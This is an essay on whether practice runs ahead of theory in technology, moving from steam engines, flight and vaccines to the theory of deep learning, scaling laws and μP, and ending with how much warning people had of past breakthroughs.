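People can find a technique by luck or persistence and then fail to improve it. In *Knowledge, Technology, and Economic Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Mokyr (1999) calls the extreme case a "singleton technique", meaning that people know only that it works. He thinks such techniques can be enormously valuable but are usually dead ends. His main example is Jenner's smallpox vaccine. Because nobody knew why it worked, it led to no vaccines against other diseases until germ theory emerged most of a century later. People also used it incorrectly, and smallpox outbreaks remained common until the end of the nineteenth century.

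One reason, in the cost model, is that a theory can apply to many inventions but has to be paid for only once. With $100 tests, each invention in the earlier example costs $100,000 by trial and error, but only $1,000 once the $1 million theory exists. Trial and error therefore reaches the first invention sooner. If the theory applies equally well to later inventions, it becomes cheaper overall at the eleventh.

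Mokyr (2008), in *The Contribution of Economic History to the study of Innovation*, similarly writes that if inventors have to "try every bottle on the shelf", better knowledge can at least "reduce the number of shelves". He doubts that skilled craftsmen could have produced the Industrial Revolution on their own, because southern and eastern Asia had plenty of them too. Craftsmen were good at making small improvements to their existing products, but some obstacles required knowledge from outside the craft. For example, bleaching held up the textile industry in the late eighteenth century until Claude Berthollet found that chlorine, which the chemist Carl Wilhelm Scheele had discovered, would bleach cloth.

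A technique can also spread more slowly when no one can explain why it works. In the nineteenth century the Hungarian physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that far fewer mothers died when doctors washed their hands. The Nobel Prize background paper suggests that his idea might have had an impact sooner if he had been able to show that handwashing killed dangerous bacteria. But Mokyr accepts that Jenner's vaccine spread without an explanation because it was so plainly better than the alternatives.

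The Cornish steam engines are harder to reconcile with Mokyr's argument. Their builders more than tripled Watt's efficiency in about fifty years, even though their theory of heat was false. Mokyr counts engineering and craft knowledge as well as science, so he could answer that the monthly reports on each engine gave the builders a broad base of knowledge. That answer is fair, but it makes his argument hard to test. Unless someone measures the knowledge separately, any long run of improvement can count as proof that people knew enough.

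Mokyr also sees a gradual and incomplete shift since the mid-nineteenth century towards science coming first. A possible explanation, based on the cost model, is that inventors tend to make the easy discoveries early, leaving those with a lower p, while each new theory is available to everyone who comes later. Cheaper tests, including simulations, favour trial and error, so the shift need not continue in every field.

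### Do theorists wait for a working machine?

LeCun argued that theory can come after trial and error because theorists leave complex phenomena alone until they matter in practice. Carnot is a good example, since he knew the record of the Cornish engines. Mokyr agrees that scientists get questions from technology, such as why high-pressure engines are more efficient or why food keeps in sealed tins.

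Practical importance does not guarantee a theory. Governments depended on secret codes for centuries, yet *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* compares cryptography before the work of Claude Shannon and later researchers to alchemy. Theorists also don't always need a practical reason to start. Maxwell developed his theory of electromagnetism before radio existed, and Einstein described stimulated emission decades before the first laser.

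LeCun's reason is also incomplete. It may explain why theorists start late, but not why builders can succeed without them. When a problem becomes important, more people work on both the theory and the device, so importance alone doesn't determine which comes first. Nuclear fission became important to governments soon after its discovery, which drew in both physicists and engineers. Theory still came before the bomb because nobody could build and test a thousand bombs.

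Some writers on AI assume the opposite of LeCun's rule. Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* treats AI as unusual because reliable technology in traditional sciences "typically emerges from theoretical understanding". If the order depends on the cost of tests and how many designs work, neither rule can hold for technology in general.

### Birds, brains and existence proofs

Birds showed that something heavier than air could fly, and brains show that a physical object can be intelligent. In the cost model, such existence proofs show that p is above zero for at least some kinds of design, so a long run of failures need not mean the goal is impossible. They do not show how hard the search will be for people using other materials. Where nature offered no known example, a calculation could provide similar encouragement, as the Frisch–Peierls memorandum did for the atomic bomb.

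People who copied birds closely mostly failed. Invention & Technology's *An Airplane Is Not A Bird* explains the trouble with ornithopters, aircraft that flap their wings. Birds flap using muscles that pull, but an engine turns a shaft, and the machinery needed to convert that rotation into flapping would probably be too heavy. A propeller, which has no counterpart in birds, uses the rotation directly. Some early designers also left off the vertical tail because birds have none, but birds can steer by bending their bodies in ways a rigid aircraft cannot.

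Copying birds could become a hindrance even when it worked. The Wrights solved the problem of control by twisting the wings, which resembled the way a bird banks. But twisting required thin, flexible wings, and later designers replaced it with hinged flaps called ailerons. Invention & Technology also attributes thin, hollowed wings to the bird model. These wings had no room for a strong internal beam, so they needed outside struts and wires. The bird model was probably only part of the cause, since British resistance to Prandtl's theory also delayed thicker wings.

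People benefit more from nature when they can use its products directly. Foxglove contains a substance that already acts on the human heart, so doctors could use the plant without knowing how to design one. Engineers cannot use a bird's wing on an aircraft in the same way.

LeCun has discussed the same problem for AI. In lecture slides, LeCun (2009) noted that "our only working example uses neurons" and asked whether simulated neurons would therefore be enough for the intelligence of a rat. He added that airplanes exploit the same aerodynamics as birds without flapping, and asked what the equivalent of aerodynamics would be for intelligence. In slides for another lecture, LeCun (2016) went further and called copying biology without understanding its principles "doomed to failure". He credited aerodynamics with showing that feathers and flapping were not crucial.

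This is hard to reconcile with his claim in December 2017 that the airplane came before aerodynamics. The dates support the later claim on this point. Cayley separated lift from thrust in 1799, more than a century before anyone had a sound theory of lift, and gliders then showed that a fixed wing could carry a person. A builder can sometimes learn which features of a natural example matter by leaving one out and seeing whether the machine still works. This test is much cheaper and safer with a computer program than with a glider.

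## Has deep learning run ahead of its theory?

Researchers developed today's neural networks largely through cheap computer experiments. Simon and colleagues, who expect a proper theory to emerge, concede that most training methods came from trial and error and that practitioners rarely use theory in their daily work. Yet mathematicians had been proving theorems about such networks for half a century before the successes of the 2010s. Most of these theorems were correct, but they were of little help in understanding the networks that later succeeded.

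### What training involves

The settings that training adjusts in a neural network are numbers called weights, or parameters. Training starts from random weights. A program runs examples through the network and computes a *loss*, a single number that measures how wrong the outputs are. For a language model, the task is to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. The program then uses the chain rule of calculus to find how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

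new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss for that weight)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. The program repeats this for many thousands of steps.

Simon and colleagues point out that researchers can record every weight and slope in a network at every moment, whereas no one could observe the steam in Newcomen's cylinder in such detail. Networks are still hard to explain because their billions of weights all affect one another. Deep learning had plenty of enabling knowledge, including calculus and the statistics of fitting curves to data, but it lacked an explanatory theory that could predict which networks would learn what.

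### The theorems that came first

In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described the perceptron, a network with one layer of adjustable weights that sorts inputs into two classes. Mathematicians soon proved that if any setting of the weights separates the classes, Rosenblatt's training rule will find one after a limited number of mistakes. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that for some simple tasks no such setting exists. A perceptron cannot tell whether exactly one of two switches is on, for example, because no straight line separates the two "yes" cases from the two "no" cases. A network with another layer can do it, and by the mid-1980s researchers had a practical way to train one, though without the guarantee that training would succeed.

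In 1989 George Cybenko and others proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function as closely as one likes, if it has enough units. This result, the universal approximation theorem, does not establish how many units are enough, whether training will find the right weights, or whether the network will be accurate on examples it has not seen.

The number of units can be enormous. In the slides for his talk *Who is afraid of non-convex loss functions?*, LeCun (2007) gave the example of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A deep circuit that combines the bits in pairs, layer by layer, needs one fewer gate than there are bits, or 19 gates for 20 bits. A standard two-layer circuit is possible in principle but impractical, because it needs a separate term for every odd pattern, or 524,288 terms for 20 bits.

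The third body of theory dealt with unseen examples. Statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began around 1970, gives bounds of this form, which hold with high probability:

error on new cases ≤ error on the training examples + penalty

The penalty depends on how flexible the whole family of models is. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, *d*, the largest number of examples that the family can label in every possible way. With *n* training examples, the penalty is very roughly √(d/n). If *d* is 500 and *n* is 50,000, the penalty is about 10 percentage points. If *d* is also 50,000, the penalty is 100 points, and the bound is useless because no error rate can exceed 100%. The practical advice was to keep models small compared with the data. A standard textbook warned that a model with no training error "will typically generalize poorly" (do badly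 on new cases).

### Did demands for proof hold neural networks back?

In 2017, LeCun accused the field of having abandoned neural networks for over ten years because they came without guarantees. He was already making this complaint in 2007, when he diagnosed the research community with an "acute convexivitis epidemic" in his slides. The popular alternative, the support vector machine, has a convex loss, which is shaped like a bowl, so moving downhill always leads to the lowest point. A neural network's loss has many dips and ridges, and no theorem guaranteed that training would reach a good solution.

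LeCun had evidence that this preference led to more errors. On 58,320 test images of objects against cluttered backgrounds, a support vector machine, which is a convex method, got 43.3 per cent wrong. A convolutional network, which is non-convex and looks for the same small patterns all over an image, got 7.8 per cent wrong. When LeCun's team left the difficult part, learning the features, to the network and replaced only its last layer with a support vector machine, the error fell to 5.9 per cent.

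But the slides also contain evidence that researchers had other reasons to prefer the alternative. On the standard test of handwritten digits, a support vector machine made 1.40 per cent errors and an ordinary two-layer network made 1.60 per cent. More specialised networks did better. One that learned first from unlabelled images made 0.95 per cent errors, and convolutional networks made 0.80 per cent or less. In a slide headed "Only Yann can do it", LeCun rejects that idea, which suggests that other people had found these networks hard to train. Computers were also slow, and labelled datasets were small. The demand for guarantees probably did delay neural networks, but LeCun was an interested party, and nobody can say how many of the ten years it accounts for.

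The field's return to neural networks supports him better. In the published conversation *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun recalls that basically every speech recogniser on a mobile phone used a neural network within eighteen months of the first papers showing an improvement. Developers adopted the networks because they had become much better than the alternatives, though no one had proved a convergence theorem in the meantime.

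LeCun's 2007 advice on network size was also ahead of theory. He said that training was unreliable when a network was just large enough for its task, and he recommended making it much larger than necessary and adding a penalty for complicated solutions. Anyone who relied on the VC bounds would have been wary of this advice.

### Networks that memorised noise

In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2016), Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed how little the older bounds explained. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. With the correct labels, a network with about 1.6 million parameters fitted every training picture and classified 86 to 89 per cent of new pictures correctly, depending on the training settings.

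They then replaced every label with one chosen at random, so the labels had no relation to the pictures. The same network again fitted all 50,000 training labels. On new pictures it was right about 10 per cent of the time, no better than guessing.

The result showed that the bounds, though still true, were useless for networks like these, because their penalty depends on what a family of networks *could* fit. Zhang's network could fit pure noise, so its VC dimension was too large for the bound to be informative. Rademacher complexity, a more refined measure, is defined by how well the models can match random labels, and here they matched them perfectly. Both penalties are the same for real and random labels, so neither can explain why the network did well when trained on real labels and failed when trained on random ones.

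### Were the puzzles special?

Zhang's team concluded that the field had yet to find a precise sense in which such large networks are simple. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a researcher at New York University, disagrees in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025). He argues that other models behave in the same way and that a suitable theory had existed for decades.

Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial with 150 powers of *x*. Such a curve would normally swing wildly between the data points. Wilson adds a penalty that grows with the power, so the fitting procedure uses high powers only when the low ones are not enough. The result is a straight line when the data lie on one, but the polynomial can still fit noise. The model is flexible enough to memorise any data but is biased towards simple answers, which Wilson calls a *soft inductive bias*. He also reproduces the experiment with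 partly random CIFAR-10 labels using a Gaussian process, an older statistical method that is not a neural network.

The theory he recommends puts the penalty on the solution that training found, not on everything it might have found. Suppose someone can compress the trained network into a file of *C* bits. Leaving out some small terms, one of these bounds is:

error on new cases ≤ error on the training examples + √(0.35 × C/n)

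In Zhang's experiment, if a network trained on the 50,000 real labels compressed to 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, the penalty would be about 24 percentage points. But a random choice among ten classes contains 3.3 bits of information, so a network that reproduces 50,000 random labels can't be compressed much below 166,000 bits, and at that size the penalty is 107 points. The bound can therefore be useful for the real labels but never for the random ones, whereas the older bounds did not distinguish the two.

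The kilobyte is hypothetical, but researchers have obtained useful bounds for real networks. Wilson cites one showing, with at least 95 per cent confidence, that a network with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

Wilson thinks double descent is another overrated mystery. As researchers enlarge a model, its error on new data often falls, then rises as the model becomes just large enough to fit every training example, and then falls again. Textbooks predicted the rise, but the second fall surprised many people when Mikhail Belkin and colleagues drew attention to it in 2019. At the peak, the model has essentially only one way to fit all the training data, usually a contorted one. A larger model can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find a simpler one. Wilson shows the same pattern in linear models and traces the first report to 1989. A 1991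 paper by LeCun and others also described it.

Not everyone accepts that these bounds solve the puzzle. *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 blog post, still calls Zhang's result "genuinely damning" for the older bounds, including the family that Wilson favours. Wilson seems right on the narrow question, since compression-based bounds do pass the test that Zhang's team set. But they explain only why a compressible network will do well on new cases, not why training produces compressible networks. Wilson calls the stronger preference for simplicity in larger networks "a fascinating open question". He also accepts that deep learning is unusual in other ways, such as how networks learn useful internal features.

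The dates in his account don't clearly support either side of the historical argument. The mathematics came before the surprise, much as Busemann's paper on swept wings came before the aircraft. But researchers first obtained useful bounds of this kind for neural networks in 2017, five years after deep networks had come to dominate image recognition, and nobody had used the theory to predict that success.

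### Scaling laws

The most useful predictions in deep learning come from an empirical pattern. Researchers at Baidu in 2017 and OpenAI in 2020 reported that a network's loss on new data falls as a power law as they increase its size, its data or its computing power. This means that each doubling removes the same fraction of the avoidable loss.

The best-known version is from 2022, when Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

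L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is that from limited data. Hoffmann's team estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, so doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term by 21 per cent, and doubling the data cuts the third by 18 per cent.

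The team then built a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of training text. The formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

Because the loss is logarithmic, a value of 1.94 means that the model typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in seven. DeepMind's earlier model, Gopher, had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, using about the same computing power. The formula gives Gopher a higher loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251, or 1.99, because the model was too large for its data. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on most tests, and other companies began to train smaller models on much more text.

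The fit itself was faulty. In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI recovered the data from one of the paper's charts and found that the published constants did not match it well. They also noticed that the stated margins of error were so narrow that they would have required hundreds of thousands of training runs. Hoffmann's team traced the problem to its fitting program, which had stopped too early. The new constants were E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. We can compare what the two sets imply for Chinchilla:

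| | Published fit, 2022 | Refit, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that no model can avoid | 1.69 | 1.817 |
| Extra loss from limited size | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from limited data | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Best size for the same computing power | 32 billion parameters | 73 billion parameters |

The refit hardly changes the predicted loss, but it greatly changes the recommended model size. The published constants imply that DeepMind should have built a model less than half the size of Chinchilla, though the exact figure is sensitive to rounding and the team itself gave about 40 billion parameters. DeepMind's two other methods pointed to a size nearer 70 billion, and the refit agrees with them. The refit also lowers by more than a third the estimate of how much of Chinchilla's loss could still have been removed with more size and data. A formula can therefore predict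 the total loss accurately while its separate terms, which look like explanations, are wrong.

The duty records of the Cornish steam engines were useful in the same way, because builders could use them to see which designs did better long before anyone could derive the figures from a theory of heat.

Simon and colleagues write that "we still do not know" why the loss follows a power law or what sets its exponents. Some theorists derive the exponents from patterns in the data, such as how often different facts or skills appear in it. Others think the network's design and training method matter too. None can reliably calculate α and β for a realistic model before training a series of models to measure them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length survey of the theory, likewise says that scaling relations do not replace understanding the mechanism.

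*thoughts on learning mechanics*, a post by a researcher in the area, explains why deriving the exponents would matter even though they are easy to measure. A single exponent reflects the data, the network's design and the training method, so a theory that predicted it correctly would probably have all three roughly right. Such a theory could also test the idea that a smooth loss curve is the sum of many small jumps, each occurring when the network learns one skill. The formula predicts only the average loss, so whether such curves can warn of dangerous abilities is a separate question.

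### Where theory guides practice

A company can run thousands of small experiments but may train its largest model only once, so the most valuable theories let engineers apply results from small models to large ones.

The learning rate is the clearest case. If it is too low, training takes too long, and if it is too high, the loss can diverge. In the usual set-up, the best learning rate falls as the network gets wider (as each layer gets more units), so a value chosen on a small network is too high for a wider one.

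Theorists got around this by studying networks of infinite width. Suppose the output is a sum over N units whose starting values are random. Many of the values cancel, so the sum grows only as √N, and dividing it by √N keeps the output at a steady size. Training moves all the units in a helpful direction at once, so their changes add up instead of cancelling, and each unit has to move by only 1/√N to shift the output by 1. With 10,000 units that is 0.01, and in an infinitely wide network it is zero. Such a network can still fit data, but its units never learn to detect anything new. This "lazy" regime was the first that theorists could solve exactly, in 2018, but it describes networks that work well poorly.

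If the designer divides the sum by N instead, each unit has to move by about 1 to shift the output by 1, however wide the network is, so the units change during training and the network learns features. In 2021, Greg Yang and Edward Hu extended this idea to networks with many layers. Their rules for scaling the starting weights and learning rates are called maximal update parameterization (μP). Under μP, the best learning rate stays almost the same as the network gets wider.

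Engineers can therefore tune a small network and copy the settings to a large one. In 2022 Yang's team tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings to train a language model with 6.7 billion parameters. The tuning took 7 per cent as much computation as the full training run, and the larger model beat the published scores of a GPT-3 model of the same size.

μP is a real case of theory improving practice, but a limited one. The proof applies to infinitely wide networks, and Simon and colleagues say that it does not fully account for how well the method works at ordinary widths. *Quick Paper Review*, a critical blog post about their paper, adds that engineers could have found the same rules by experiment or from a simple toy model. That is true of many useful theories, including Prandtl's wing theory, since the Wrights had already found the advantage of long wings in their wind tunnel.

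Theory also gives a rule for batch size, the number of examples that the program averages over before each step. If engineers double both the batch size and the learning rate and take half as many steps, training follows almost the same path. Engineers used this as a rule of thumb before theorists derived it by treating the randomness in training like the random jostling of a particle. In 2022, another team used the same approach to derive a different rule for the more complicated training methods that language models use, in which the learning rate should rise with the square root of the batch size.

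### Learning mechanics

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues used such results to argue that a real theory is emerging. They call the theory "learning mechanics", after the branches of physics that describe how things move. It would predict averages over many weights and examples, as the gas laws predict pressure without following each molecule. They offer five lines of evidence and acknowledge a gap in each.

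| Line of evidence | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified networks that theorists can solve exactly | Purely linear networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first | A solvable model of a realistic deep network |
| Limits | Infinitely wide networks follow simpler equations | Proof that real networks are approximations to them |
| Simple empirical laws | Scaling laws | A way to derive the exponents |
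| Training settings that theorists can separate and explain | Learning rates that carry over under μP | An account of every setting |
| Behaviour that different networks share | Image generators of different designs make nearly the same picture from the same random noise | An agreed measure of similarity |

A discovery about the learning rate shows how regularities can turn into theory. The loss near a low point can be pictured as a valley with curvature λ. Each training step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηλ. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a curvature of 15, the factor is −0.5, so the weights overshoot but end up closer to the bottom. With a curvature of 25, the factor is −1.5, and the weights move further away with each step. The boundary is a curvature of 2/η, which is 20 here, and textbooks advised choosing a learning rate that kept the curvature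 safely below it.

In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss while training networks on all their data at once. The curvature rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed near that value while the loss kept falling. In 2022 Alex Damian and colleagues explained why training does not diverge. When the weights start to bounce back and forth, the bouncing pushes them to where the curvature is lower again. Later related work closely predicts the path of the weights. Researchers still don't fully understand why the curvature rises in realistic networks.

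Even so, Simon and colleagues call present understanding "primitive" and the training of large models "more alchemy than science", which is close to what Rahimi said in 2017. Their paper's title is a forecast, and they hope ten open problems will be solved within a decade.

*Quick Paper Review* finds the case for some theory of deep learning stronger than the case for a useful or broad one. Its author writes that the field has mostly explained existing results, and that engineers who build language models report little use for it. The proposed theory is also not meant to identify which procedures a particular network has learned. Three days later, in *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, the same author partly retracted the criticism. μP had seemed to be the work of one brilliant individual, but after reading more of the work that led to it, the author saw a line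 of research that had built on itself for years and made predictions that experiments confirmed. The post still calls μP perhaps the field's clearest application and notes that some people would call it the only one.

In *Position* (June 2026), Biderman, Khan and colleagues also want researchers to study training, but they care more about particular behaviours than about averages. They complain that companies let a model develop a fault and then patch it. When OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts like "CEO", the company secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to people's prompts, which changed the pictures without changing the model.

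Biderman's team would judge progress by whether researchers can predict a property before training ends, correct it during training, and eventually design training to produce it. So far, researchers can routinely make such predictions only for loss. Memorisation, in which a model can repeat passages of its training text, is a promising second case. Partly trained versions of a large model were better predictors of what it would finally memorise than smaller, fully trained models were. The team also warns that a curve fitted to past runs can predict a property without explaining it, as the two Chinchilla fits illustrate.

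### Could practice stay ahead for good?

*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, from March 2026, argues that practice "may permanently outpace" theory. If people could fully explain a large language model, they could write its behaviour down as human-readable rules. Those rules would be an expert system, the kind of program that AI companies built in the 1980s from interviews with specialists. Expert systems were much weaker than language models, so the paper concludes that no such rules can capture what makes language models valuable.

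The history is sound, but the conclusion does not follow from it. The expert systems of the 1980s contained only the rules people managed to write at the time, so their weakness does not show that every possible set of rules would be weak. The argument also assumes that an explanation must reproduce everything a system does, but thermodynamics explains the limits of a steam engine without tracking individual molecules. The paper makes a better point when it observes that no theory before 2020 predicted that training a program to guess the next word would produce reasoning and conversation. Even LeCun, who had worked on learning by prediction for years and had expected the breakthrough to come from video, tells Manyika that he was surprised by how well it worked for text.

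Worden (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *AI and World Models*. He argues that any theory of a trained network would have to list billions of weights, and that the only way to use the list would be to run the network. He compares such a network to a calculator that looks up its answers in a huge table of unknown origin. Even if it gets 120 multiplications right, nobody has grounds to trust the next one, whereas engineers can prove that an ordinary calculator always works because its design is simple.

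This is too strong as a claim about all theory, because scaling laws and compression bounds predict a network's average performance without listing its weights. It is more convincing about safety, because Worden is worried about rare failures and uses that differ from the tests, and average performance tells us little about either. He also writes that engineers "have always understood the devices they make", and gives steam engines as an example. But Arthur Woolf spent years correcting a steam engine he had designed from a false rule about steam.

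### Proofs with help from AI

AI systems have begun to contribute to the mathematics of learning. For *Relatively Smart II*, a September 2026 paper in learning theory, researchers asked GPT-5.6 Pro to prove a theorem about the simplest learning method, which picks whatever rule makes the fewest mistakes on the training examples. The model's first proof gave a slightly weaker result than the final one, which came out of further exchanges. The model also helped prove that, in a certain setting, no efficient method of a given kind can exploit unlabelled data, though the researchers had to correct serious flaws in several of its suggestions. The researchers posed the questions and wrote the definitions themselves.

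*VALG* (August 2026) describes a system of AI agents that does more of the work alone. Its developers tried it on nine subproblems from five open problems that theorists posed for that year's Conference on Learning Theory. When a proof fails, the system checks whether the fault is in a single step, the plan of the proof or the statement of the theorem, and then revises that part. The statement often has to change in this field because theorems about learning depend on assumptions about the data and the training.

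Simon and colleagues considered the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They thought AI was unlikely to solve the theory of deep learning suddenly and on its own, and expected human experts to stay involved. Both of these papers appeared within five months of that guess about the pace of progress. Faster proofs would help most where researchers already know what they want to prove. Researchers don't yet know this for scaling laws, because they haven't agreed which features of ordinary text a theorem about the exponents should assume.

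## How much warning did people have of past breakthroughs?

Nobody used a theory to predict that deep networks would take over image recognition, or that language models would hold conversations. People had more warning of some older breakthroughs. The warning came from a theory that implied the breakthrough was possible, a measured trend heading towards it, or a crude first version.

| Breakthrough | Theory | Measured trend | Crude first version |
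|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomen's engine, 1712 | Papin's design, based on air pressure, 1690 | None | Savery's pump, 1698 |
| Powered flight, 1903 | No sound theory of lift | Lighter engines, from about 1880 | Lilienthal's gliders, 1890s |
| Fission reactor, 1942, and bomb, 1945 | Szilard's chain reaction, 1934; fission explained, 1939 | None | Small trial piles for the reactor, none for the bomb |
| Penicillin in patients, 1941 | None | Better drugs for infections, from 1910 | Fleming's mould extract, 1929 |
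| Laser, 1960 | Einstein, 1917; Townes and Schawlow, 1958 | Brighter lamps, from the 1930s | The maser, 1954 |

Measured trends gave the least warning in these five cases. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half to twice the strength of TNT by weight. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the first nuclear weapons at around 4,500 times the strength of TNT. Lamps were getting brighter before 1960, but nobody could have predicted a laser's narrow beam from that trend.

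A crude early version of a technology gives warning only if people recognise what it could become. Twelve years before doctors injected penicillin into a patient, Alexander Fleming had a mould extract that killed bacteria, but he insisted it was suitable only for surface infections. Korzekwa attributes most of the delay to scepticism and disagreements about penicillin's chemistry and usefulness. When Howard Florey and Ernst Chain at Oxford tried injecting it, their apparatus could not make enough to save the first patient.

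### Three famous misjudgements

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, argued in an October 2017 essay that people seldom recognise the signs of a coming breakthrough. He wrote that an important technology very often still seems decades away five years before it arrives, even to the scientists closest to it. His main examples are remarks by Wilbur Wright, Enrico Fermi and Ernest Rutherford.

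According to Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Wilbur Wright confessed in a speech in Paris in November 1908 that he had told his brother Orville in 1901 that men would not fly for fifty years, and said he had avoided predictions ever since. He was recalling the remark seven years later, and other versions differ. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Further Gliding and Wind Tunnel Experiments* has Wilbur predicting that people would fly, but not in the brothers' lifetime. Orville remembered him saying "not within a thousand years", and according to *Flying*, he said it on the journey home from Kitty Hawk in August 1901.

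The brothers' new glider had just produced about a third of the lift they had calculated, so the remark looks more like disappointment than a considered forecast, and the figure of fifty years is unreliable. Wilbur had told his father in September 1900 that he believed flight was possible. In December 1902, after the wind-tunnel tests and a successful glider, he wrote to a friend that they planned a larger machine for the next year and would then, if all went well, "apply a motor". They flew under power within a year of that letter.

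Early in 1939, weeks after news of fission reached America, Szilard asked the physicist Isidor Rabi to warn Fermi that uranium might release neutrons, sustain a chain reaction and make bombs possible (Szilard, *Reminiscences*, 1968). Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and Rabi asked him why, he said the possibility was remote, and then put it at 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

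Yudkowsky describes this as 90 per cent confidence that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction. That is a fair reading of the number, but it omits that nobody had yet measured whether fission released neutrons, though Fermi himself had suggested it might. In *The Genesis of the Nuclear Energy Project*, he recalled physicists at a Washington conference that January discussing fission as a source of power "in semi-jocular earnest". After the conference, he set up an experiment to look for the neutrons. Szilard and Walter Zinn saw them on March 3, and Fermi's experiment soon confirmed their result, so his doubts about the neutrons lasted only a few weeks.

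Later retellings have made the context even less clear. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that Yudkowsky co-wrote, goes almost directly from Szilard's idea in 1933 to Fermi's reply, as if Fermi were judging chain reactions in general. In his essay, Yudkowsky also writes that Fermi said in about 1940 that useful power from fission was fifty years away, but admits to having lost the source.

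In a speech to the British Association in September 1933, Rutherford said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for a source of power was talking "moonshine". *The Times* reported it the next day. He was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. Most of the protons missed, so the experimenters put in far more energy than they got out. Rutherford was right about that method but wrong to generalise from it, because Szilard soon saw how neutrons might do better. Yudkowsky calls the remark a judgement on fission, but nobody discovered fission for another five years.

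### Peak knowledge and average knowledge

Yudkowsky's main argument holds even if the exact wording of these remarks is wrong. A technology arrives when the best-informed team can build it, but most forecasts come from people with an average expert's knowledge. An average expert sees several unsolved problems and concludes that the technology is far away, when the leading team may already have solved some of them without telling anyone. By autumn 1942 Fermi knew that the reactor was close, but a physicist outside the project could still have thought a reactor was decades away when one was already running under a Chicago sports stadium.

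The invention of the airplane shows this effect clearly. On October 9, 1903, the *New York Times* guessed that mathematicians and mechanics might need one million to ten million years to build a working flying machine. That same day, Orville Wright wrote in his diary, "We started assembly today." Octave Chanute, who had corresponded with the Wright brothers for three years, visited their camp that November and called their machine the most promising attempt at flight so far. He had access to the people doing the work, though his theory was no better than that of the newspaper's writer.

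Yudkowsky adds that experts tend to judge a distant goal by how hard it would be with current tools. He once asked a panel of leading AI researchers, who had agreed that human-level AI was far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One said that no program would reach 80 or 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which are sentences that test whether a program can tell what a pronoun refers to. Within months a program reached about 70 per cent. The prediction held, but programs passed 80 per cent in 2019, soon after the two years ended.

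People may not act even on good evidence, because they watch one another for a cue. In a 1968 experiment that Yudkowsky describes, psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Of the students who were alone, 75 per cent reacted, but five of the eight groups of three did nothing. A fire alarm works partly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, and Yudkowsky thinks no event before a breakthrough can serve as such an alarm.

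Szilard and Fermi had much the same evidence in 1939 but disagreed about what caution required. Fermi thought it cautious to play down the chance of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it cautious to assume one would happen and prepare. When Szilard asked the US Navy for research money that summer, six years before the first atomic bomb, he learned that it had almost no way to provide any.

### Were the forecasters really so bad?

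Some of these misses are what good forecasting would produce. Suppose a breakthrough has a 2 per cent chance of happening each year, whatever has happened before. The expected wait is fifty years, and it stays at fifty years until the breakthrough happens. The chance that it comes within two years is:

1 − 0.98² ≈ 4 per cent

So if 25 people each correctly give an expected wait of fifty years for a different technology of this kind, about one of them will see the breakthrough within two years, and that is the forecast people quote. This partly supports Yudkowsky, because the expected wait can stay the same until just before the breakthrough. But it also means that a fifty-year forecast made two years before a breakthrough does not show that the speaker reasoned badly.

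The collection that traces Wilbur's remark also includes forecasts that turned out well. In 1901 the novelist H. G. Wells expected a successful airplane long before 2000, "and very probably before 1950". He based this on publicly available work by Lilienthal, Chanute and other experimenters. In 1809 George Cayley was "perfectly confident" that people would carry their families and goods by air at 20 to 100 miles per hour. He was right that this was possible but wrong that it would happen soon.

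People tend to forget failed predictions of success. In 1791 the poet and physician Erasmus Darwin wrote that steam would "soon" carry a flying chariot through the air. In 1850 the balloonist John Wise promised that the next generation would travel anywhere on Earth by balloon at a hundred miles per hour. By 1890 an American engineering magazine's editors were complaining that people had been saying "the day is at hand" for at least a century. Anyone who dismissed such promises would have been right until the first powered aeroplane flight in 1903.

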